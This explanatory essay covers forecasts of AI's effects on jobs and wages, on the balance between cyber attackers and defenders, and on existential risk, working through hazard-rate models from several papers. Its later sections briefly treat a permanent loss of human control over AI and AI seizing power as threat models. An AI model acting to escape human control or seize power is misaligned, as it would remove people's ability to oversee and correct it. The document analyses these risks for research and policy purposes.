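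This forecast is surprisingly mild, because the survey counted a capability only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Respondents were therefore imagining machines that could take over most work at no extra cost, and they must have expected slow adoption or lasting demand for people to keep more than half of adults in the labour force. They were also very unsure, with an 80% range for participation in 2050 of 45.5 to 61%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Rapid technical progress since the survey closed may have made the 14% too low, but it would not settle the disagreement about economic effects.

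A panel of economists polled by the University of Chicago's Clark Center in May 2026 was also "rather unsure" whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years, according to Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*. In a survey of more than 100 economists and labour market experts for Indeed Hiring Lab, part of a job-search company, 57% expected downward pressure on college graduates' wages over the next year, and 34% expected it for workers without a degree. The Indeed panel still expected unemployment to stay fairly low.

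### The case for a temporary loss

Even a forecast of job growth can include a painful transition. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) argue that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. They estimate that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change occupation. About 60% of the job growth is in the best-paid two-fifths of jobs, while more than 70% of the job losses are in the worst-paid two-fifths. An office clerk who becomes a medical technician could therefore end up better off.

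The clerk first has to move into a new job, and only about one in seven of these workers could do that with little or no retraining. More than 9 million would need more retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential. Whether their loss is temporary depends partly on how many people the economy can retrain at once.

### A queue for retraining

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models this limit. In his main comparison, AI eventually takes over 35% of work, and a tenth of that change has already happened at the start. Only the speed varies. If a is the fraction of the change completed so far, then

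change in a per year = κ × a × (1 − a)

Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% complete with κ = 0.3, and 4.4 years with κ = 1. It is fastest at the halfway point, when the slow path displaces 0.35 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 2.6% of the workforce a year and the fast path displaces 8.75%.

Displaced workers then join a queue for retraining and new work. If U is the number in the queue and Z is the most people the economy can move into new work in a year, the number who succeed each year is

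M = Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 × U/Z))

The figure of 1.26 comes from federal training records and implies that a worker who faces no queue needs about nine and a half months. Levy Yeyati sets Z at 2.625% of the workforce, which equals peak displacement on the slow path. Longer queues then have the following effect.

| Queue, share of workforce | Moved into new work per year | Average wait if the queue stays that long and nobody gives up |
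|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 years |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |

As waits grow, more people give up and retire or claim disability benefits. Pay also falls when many people move into the same new occupations, which makes waiting less worthwhile.

Levy Yeyati adjusted the model so that 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force on the slow path, to match a January 2024 government survey of displaced workers. The model then produces a figure of 26% for the fast path. Both paths displace another 31.5% of the workforce in total, so lasting departures rise from about 2.5% of the workforce on the slow path to 8.2% on the fast one.

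The benefit of faster adoption is that the economy reaches the same higher level of productivity sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates how large the eventual gain must be for its earlier arrival to offset the extra losses. For market output, the required gain is 12.0%, of which 8.1 percentage points come from the work lost when people leave and 3.8 from the time spent in the queue (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

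Welfare has a lower threshold because people who stop working gain free time. An experiment by Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais suggests that people value this time at 58% of the pay they could have earned, so only 42% of the first loss counts:

0.42 × 8.1 + 3.8 = 7.2%

Both thresholds are one-off increases in the level of labour productivity, not annual growth rates. Levy Yeyati compares them with two scenarios based on OECD estimates. A 9.4% gain would justify the faster path on welfare grounds but not on output grounds, and a 4.1% gain would not justify it on either.

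Nobody has measured the capacity Z, the model's most important unknown. Doubling it cuts the welfare threshold from 7.2% to 3.4%, and halving it raises the threshold to 9.0%. At the lowest capacity he considers, the threshold drops back to 7.6%, because so many people give up even on the slow path that speeding up does less additional damage. The threshold also varies with the share of work AI eventually takes over, from 3.8% at a 25% share to 9.9% at 45%.

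The model may exaggerate the harm, because it assumes that every automated job puts someone in the queue and that the occupations that absorb them get no boost from AI. Cheaper goods could increase spending and create jobs elsewhere. Firms can also shrink by not replacing people who retire, but if careers last 45 years, only about 2.2% of workers retire each year, far below the 8.75% displaced at the fast path's peak. The young people whom firms no longer hire would also still need other work. However, the model leaves out the value of skills that are useless in a new job, which made up much of the loss for the displaced workers in Pennsylvania.

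### Recovery through policy and the kind of AI built

A queue of displaced workers gives governments a reason to act early. Levy Yeyati estimates that, at the peak of the slow path, one more displaced worker loses the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings and costs others in the queue another 1.29 years of earnings by making them wait longer. If the worker were displaced five years after the peak, the cost to others would be 0.46 years of earnings. A company that automates a job at the peak does not pay for the delay it imposes on other displaced workers, so it may go ahead even when society would gain from waiting.

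Expanding retraining in advance would shorten the queue for it. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, 72% of economists supported a retraining programme but gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy. They expected it to raise labour force participation by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people, in the rapid scenario. Existing efforts are small. The federal programme that Levy Yeyati bases his timing on trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year, though most people find new work without it.

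Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to keep demand for workers high instead of relying on cash payments. Irwin and Brown describe his proposal to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. If employers have to compete for staff, workers can also bargain for better pay. The most direct version of this idea is a job guarantee, which 57% of the public but only 14% of economists supported.

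The kind of AI that companies build may matter too. In the ADP data, young people's employment fell where AI mainly automated tasks and held up where it mainly assisted people, which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument that new tasks can offset displacement. But people may have automated the shrinking jobs because their tasks were the easiest to automate, so the data do not show that developers could have protected those jobs by designing AI differently.

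A tool that assists one worker can also replace another. Furman thinks AI could do 95% of his first job at the Council if senior economists directed it. The senior economists would become more productive, but junior ones would lose the chance to learn from them. Each firm saves money by not training beginners and can hope to hire experienced people from its rivals, but if every firm does this, experienced workers will eventually become scarce. That shortage might lead firms to hire beginners again, but too late for people who graduated in the meantime.

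A forecast that recovery will depend on policy is hard to disprove unless the forecaster specifies the policy. Otherwise, the forecaster can blame any disappointment on governments for doing too little.

### Wages that rise and then fall

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do every task people can do. The model divides work into small tasks of differing complexity, and machines can do more complex ones each year. Production requires a mix of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the slowest tasks limit total output.

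Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do and k the number of machines per worker. A machine does as much of an automated task as a worker would. With the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations, and the technology level set to 1 for simplicity, their equations become

output per worker = 1 / [Φ²/k + (1 − Φ)²]

wage = (1 − Φ)² × (output per worker)²

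These hold until labour stops being scarcer than machines. With nine machines per worker, that happens when machines can do 90% of tasks.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

Wages rise at first because machines free people to concentrate on the tasks that were holding production back. They fall later because too many people crowd into the tasks that remain. When 90% of tasks are automated, nine machines cover those tasks and one worker covers the rest, so every task gets the same effort. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine and earns the same.

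Investment can keep wages from falling as long as some tasks still need people. If the number of machines per worker rises from 9 to 27 while automation advances from 80% to 90% of tasks, the wage rises from 3.2 to 6.3 instead of falling to 1.0. But when machines can do every task, the wage is 1.0 however many machines there are.

Past recoveries relied on the first situation. In Allen's 2009 model of Engels' pause, investment eventually raised wages because machines needed workers to run them. When dialling replaced telephone operators, young women found work as secretaries and waitresses because no machine could do those jobs. Korinek and Suh accept that technology creates new jobs, but see them as new combinations of old abilities. A prompt engineer, for example, has to define a goal, write instructions for an AI system, and read and judge its answer. An AI that can do all of these can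 also do the new job, so the long record of technology creating new jobs is weak evidence about what happens once such an AI exists.

They simulate four possibilities.

| Scenario | Wages |
|---|---|
| Each year machines learn to do 1% of the remaining tasks | Rise indefinitely |
| Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
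| A burst of automation, followed by slow progress on the hardest tasks | Collapse, then start to grow again around year 9 |

The same model can therefore produce steady growth, a lasting fall or a J-curve. The 5- and 20-year figures are assumptions based on a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023 about when AGI might arrive.

Some of the other assumptions are extreme. Machines in the simulations produce half their own value every year, so a fully automated economy grows by 18% a year. With less productive machines, investment would be slower, and wages would take longer to recover after the burst. If 10% of income went to owners of scarce minerals or land, wages would peak after about ten years and then decline, even in the most gradual scenario. But AI that speeds up invention would raise both wages and the returns on machines.

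### Scarce work, human service and shared ownership

One reply to the forecast of a later fall is that AI will never be able to do everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise forever if enough difficult tasks remain, as long as investment keeps up with automation. In the example with 27 machines per worker, it was enough for 10% of tasks to remain.

People may also insist that a human do certain jobs even when a machine could. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough of this work keeps labour scarce and wages growing. Personal care, home health and nursing top the list of fields where economists surveyed for Indeed Hiring Lab expect job postings to grow, though partly because AI currently cannot do the physical work. Nobody knows how much extra customers would pay for a human nurse if a robot were as good. The demand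 could also favour a few people, such as famous performers. When Korinek and Suh allow for different skills, a shrinking group of stars can earn ever more while most workers' pay collapses.

Another reply is that people do not have to live on wages. In the table, output per worker rises from 6.9 to 10.0 as automation goes from 70% to 90%, even though the wage falls from 4.3 to 1.0. If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, everyone's income would rise to 10.0.

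Suppose instead that the richest tenth own 80% of the machines. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect the richest tenth to hold that share of all wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

| Tasks machines can do | Average income, richest tenth | Average income, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25.2 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 73.0 | 3.0 |

Most people then become poorer while the economy grows by 44%. Shared ownership could prevent this, but either people need to buy their shares while they still have wages to save from, or governments have to tax the owners and distribute the money. Incomes would then recover without wages recovering. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the economy would give up an increasing share of output.

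### Which observations would tell the forecasts apart?

Current data do not distinguish the four forecasts very well. A growing shortage of entry-level jobs would fit a temporary loss, a recovery that needs help from policy, or the start of a lasting fall. Steady total employment fits both the forecast of little harm and the early stage of a forecast in which wages rise before they collapse.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes a dashboard that tracks employment in the ADP data by work experience and exposure to AI. Like the study, it cannot show whether people who missed out on a first job later recover. The following tests use dates and thresholds that a forecaster could commit to now.

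| Forecast | What to check | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary loss | Earnings in 2032 of people who graduated in 2023–2026, compared with earlier graduates at the same age | They are still more than 5% behind |
| Recovery that depends on policy | Re-employment by 2032 in states that greatly expand retraining before 2028, compared with similar states | No difference |
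| Little aggregate harm | Share of 25- to 54-year-olds in the labour force in 2030 | A fall of more than two points since 2025, without a recession |
| Wages that rise, then fall | Real wages after AI can do nearly all tasks as cheaply as people | Wages keep rising for five years |

Measuring participation only among people aged 25 to 54 reduces the effect of ageing, which would lower the overall rate even without AI. The test for wages that rise and then fall has no fixed date because nobody knows when AI will reach that point. A forecaster who expects AI to reach it by 2030 should accept the result in 2035.

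If wages collapse, wage data alone may not show for years whether the fall is temporary. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse early both when AI is about to automate everything and when it has automated only the easier tasks. When only the easier tasks have been automated, wages do not start to recover until about year nine. New occupations could give an earlier indication. A recovery remains possible if people are still doing most of the work in new occupations several years after they appear, but further investment is unlikely to bring wages back if AI takes over each one within a year or two.

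## Forecasts that AI's dangers will rise and then decline

Several forecasters expect AI attacks or accidents to become more likely for some years, until better defences make them rarer. Some of the harm that AI could do before then would be permanent. The most detailed of these forecasts concerns computer security.

### Why attackers might gain first

Software contains flaws that let intruders steal data or take control of a computer. Tools that find these flaws faster help both defenders, who can repair them, and attackers, who can exploit them until someone repairs them.

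Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides improve together. Suppose a system has N flaws. Attackers find A of them at random, and defenders find D at random and repair them. On average, the number left for attackers to use is

usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 10 at random. On average, attackers have 9 they can use because defenders missed them. If each side finds 50, attackers have 25. If each finds 90, they have 9 again, and if each finds all 100, they have none. Attackers gain at first because two small random samples overlap little, and lose later because defenders have missed so few flaws.

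The same reasoning applies to some land wars. An army too small to cover a whole border leaves gaps, as France did in 1940, when its main fortifications stopped short of the Belgian frontier. If both sides had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap.

Four conditions are enough to produce this pattern. First, fully defending a point must stop any attack there. Second, defenders must eventually be able to cover every point. Third, attackers must be able to find gaps before then. Fourth, attackers must achieve something if they get through even one gap, and nothing if they get through none.

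Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and a fifth of the interceptors miss, two out of ten missiles get through, or twenty out of a hundred. The attacker keeps gaining as both sides spend more, because a ship can't completely surround itself with interceptors.

Biological attacks may also fit this pattern poorly. A software fix can be copied to millions of computers at almost no cost, but someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

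Even in software, the early gain for attackers is uncertain. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. The later gain for defenders is also uncertain, because the formula assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but companies write new code every day.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

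In April 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public, to look for flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

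Anthropic's forecast follows a J-curve. The company warns of an "interim period" in which people find software flaws quickly but fix them slowly, and hopes that software will later be much safer and hacking much rarer. It doesn't say when the turning point will come. Anthropic also sells security tools, so it may benefit from the warning, though the figures it has published on repairs are unflattering.

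Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, the maintainers had repaired 75, or 14%. Many are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. This matters because Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats every flaw that defenders find as repaired. If they repair only a fraction r of them, it becomes

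usable flaws = A × (N − rD) / N

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if defenders repair all they find | Usable if they repair 80% | Usable if they repair 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 47 |
| 80 | 16 | 29 | 71 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 86 |

Unless defenders repair more than half of the flaws they find, better tools keep helping attackers and the turning point never comes.

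The 14% figure is probably too low as a long-run estimate. Most of the reports were recent, maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed some fixes. Companies that own their code can move faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and business customers used another Anthropic model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

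A published security fix protects only those who install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag behind in security, points out that the optimistic argument assumes companies will invest in defence. A hospital running ten-year-old software may be fully exposed to the early danger and benefit little later.

Installing security fixes faster is also risky. Anthropic advises network operators to spend less time testing and deploying them, but a poorly tested update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. AI did not cause that outage, but companies have more reason to rush updates when AI finds many flaws.

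The figures from Project Glasswing count software flaws, not break-ins, so they can't show whether computer security got worse in 2026. They do show that the number of people available to check and repair software now limits progress more than the ability to find flaws does. A forecaster who expects defenders to win should therefore say how quickly repairs will speed up. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side AI favours, since people should try to help defenders either way. That is reasonable advice for a government choosing policies, but anyone who predicts a safer future still needs to say which side AI will favour.

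### Adding up the risk

Most victims of a computer attack can eventually restore their systems, but nobody could recover from an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. For such risks, the total danger before things become safe is what matters.

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The chance of getting through a whole period depends on the sum of the hazard rates:

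chance of survival = e^(−sum of yearly hazard rates)

| Path | Sum of yearly hazard rates | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year for 100 years, then no risk | 1.0 | 37% |
| 3% a year for 20 years, then no risk | 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.2% a year for 1,000 years | 2.0 | 14% |

A brief period of 3% risk a year is safer overall than a century at 1%. The path with the lowest yearly risk is the worst of the three because the risk lasts so long.

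### How growth could pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this arithmetic to argue that faster technological progress can make humanity safer. In their main model, with the settings they use for a simulation, the yearly hazard is

hazard = 0.00012 × A × x²

A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume. They consume a fraction x of that amount and give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic monitoring or banning a profitable but dangerous technology.

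When A is 10 and people consume all their income, the hazard is 0.12% a year. If technology then doubles and they still consume all their income, the hazard doubles to 0.24%. But if they keep consuming the same amount as before and spend all the new income on safety, x falls to one half and the hazard falls to 0.06%.

In the model, poor societies choose consumption over safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so at some point they start to pay for safety. The hazard rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

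The curve doesn't guarantee survival, which requires the value of an extra dollar to fall by more than half whenever consumption doubles. Otherwise people never spend enough on safety, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. The simulation assumes a fall of about 65%, in line with common estimates in economics.

If the hazard today is 0.1% a year, the simulated world has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. The hazard peaks roughly 25 years from now, but about nine-tenths of the remaining danger comes after the peak. In the long run, the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

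### The case for going faster

Faster growth helps in this model because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology and sooner become rich enough to want more safety. Expecting a better future also gives them a reason to protect it now. If technology instead stopped advancing while the hazard was 0.1% a year, and nothing else changed, the chance of survival would halve about every 700 years.

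Jumping ten years ahead in the simulation raises the chance of survival only slightly, from about 65% to 65.7%. But in a 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high, while many people assume that slower progress must be safer.

*AI acceleration*, a commentary in the newsletter Faster, Please!, uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model to suggest that faster AI progress may be safer. This goes beyond their model, because they mostly consider speeding up all technology at once, including the technologies that make people safer. Speeding up AI alone can increase the danger.

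Suppose good safeguards will take ten years to develop however fast AI improves, and that dangerous AI poses a 2% risk to human survival each year until they are ready. If dangerous AI arrives in year 8, people face two years of risk and have a 96% chance of survival. If it arrives in year 3, they face seven years of risk and the chance falls to 87%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example of their own, in which speeding up technology without speeding up safety reduces the chance of survival to zero.

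### Risks that speed or money cannot reduce

Some dangers come from creating a technology rather than from living with it. If humanity has to run ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of disaster, its chance of survival is about 90% whether it runs them over one year or ten. Going faster lowers that chance if running several experiments at once makes each more dangerous. Humanity can avoid the risk from the most dangerous experiments only by skipping them.

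Safety spending may also fail to keep up with the danger. Suppose the hazard quadruples whenever technology doubles, and halving the share of income that people consume only halves it. If technology doubles and people spend all their new income on safety, the hazard still doubles. In that case, no amount of growth produces a Kuznets curve, because people can keep the hazard from rising only by consuming less and less.

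The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the version of the model that Aschenbrenner published in 2020. *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper, explains that this version linked risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. The 2024 version meets this objection by linking risk to technology. But it still assumes that spending on safety can make people safe enough, and nobody has shown this for AI.

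The most serious practical objection is that the model assumes decisions are made by a planner who weighs everyone's consumption against everyone's survival, while a company has different incentives. Suppose releasing an AI system would earn a company $1 billion but carry a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a planner would refuse. If the company is worth $1 trillion and can lose no more than that, its own expected loss is only $100 million, so it has good reason to go ahead.

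Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing down could reduce risk if governments fail badly enough for long enough, but they think the failure would have to be large to outweigh the benefits of growth. Competition between AI companies, and between countries that each fear losing the lead, could plausibly produce a failure that large.

### Buying time for safety research

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the hazard approach to AI alone. Its scenario covers the 18 months from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan uses a 75% chance of this happening if companies go at full speed, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39.

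Slowing down does not help by itself, because it exposes people to each AI system for longer and leaves the danger of building the next one unchanged. But delay gives researchers time to learn how to control later systems. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research multiplies all later hazards by 0.36. If that year came before the dangerous period and added no risk of its own, the total hazard would fall to about 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe to 39%. The chance would be 56% if the research were half as productive, and would stay at 75% if it were useless.

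A company could do better by moving more of its computing power to safety. Under Gan's preferred policy, the company does only safety research for up to a year, then develops AI at the usual pace while still doing far more safety research than before. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2%, or to 8% if research is about 30% less productive than Gan assumes. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

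Gan acknowledges that these percentages come from judgment rather than measurement. Nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, or whether lessons from today's systems will apply to much more capable ones. But the model shows that waiting is worthwhile if it reduces future danger by more than it adds in the meantime, so optimists and pessimists need to settle whether it would. That depends on what people do with the time.

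### Amodei's technological adolescence

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the dangerous period to growing up in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He recalled a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence. He believes humanity is entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable", and that it is unclear whether humanity's institutions are mature enough. Semafor reported that the dangers he describes include AI seizing power, dictators using AI for repression and individuals making biological weapons.

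Amodei's metaphor is more reassuring than his argument. Nearly all teenagers grow up, and parents know this because they have seen many others do it. Amodei doesn't claim that humanity will get through the dangerous period, so his essay is best read as a conditional forecast that AI will become safe if companies and governments act well.

Amodei seems to have changed his view of what acting well requires. In January he argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. In a June essay he worried that early government action was at least a year behind the technology. By September, according to Gan, he wanted to slow the growth of AI's capabilities to gain a year or two for safety work.

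In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Amodei's essay good in many respects but argued that it played down the stakes and considered only modest gains in AI's abilities. Safeguards that work after modest gains might fail if AI becomes far more capable than people. Lawfare advised readers to be somewhat sceptical because Amodei has a large financial interest in AI. That interest could bias him towards thinking that the danger is manageable and that a careful company should keep building. It would give him a reason to exaggerate the danger only if he expected fear to bring in customers or rules that suit Anthropic.

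### A loss with no recovery

A country that loses a tenth of its income for ten years can make up the loss later. Expected values can make a catastrophe look just as recoverable. If a technology has a 90% chance of doubling everyone's income and a 10% chance of killing everyone, average income across the possibilities rises by 80%. But if everyone dies, no recovery can follow, and the income they might have gained doesn't compensate them.

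History is also a poor guide to how often such gambles fail. If 1,000 civilisations each faced a hazard of 0.1% a year for 80 years, about 923 would survive, compared with about 202 if the hazard were 2%. At either level of hazard, historians in the surviving civilisations would find no catastrophe in their records.

Philosophers disagree about whether people should treat their own survival as evidence of low risk. Survival is more likely when the risk is low, which suggests that they should, but nobody could have observed their own failure to survive. Even if survival counts as evidence, 80 years is a short record. With a risk of almost 4% a year, the chance of surviving 80 years would still be about one in twenty.

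Researchers can also use the survival of other species to estimate the risk from natural disasters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based partly on how long mammal species typically last, that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. No other species has built advanced AI, so researchers can't estimate its risk this way. Near misses and smaller accidents can help them estimate it, but only if minor failures resemble the ones that would end in catastrophe.

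This also makes optimistic forecasters look better than they should. Anyone who predicted that humanity would survive a dangerous technology has been right so far, even if the prediction was reckless. The same problem affects the astronomer's question in *Contact*. The aliens could have told her how they survived, but not how many other civilizations had done the same things and died.
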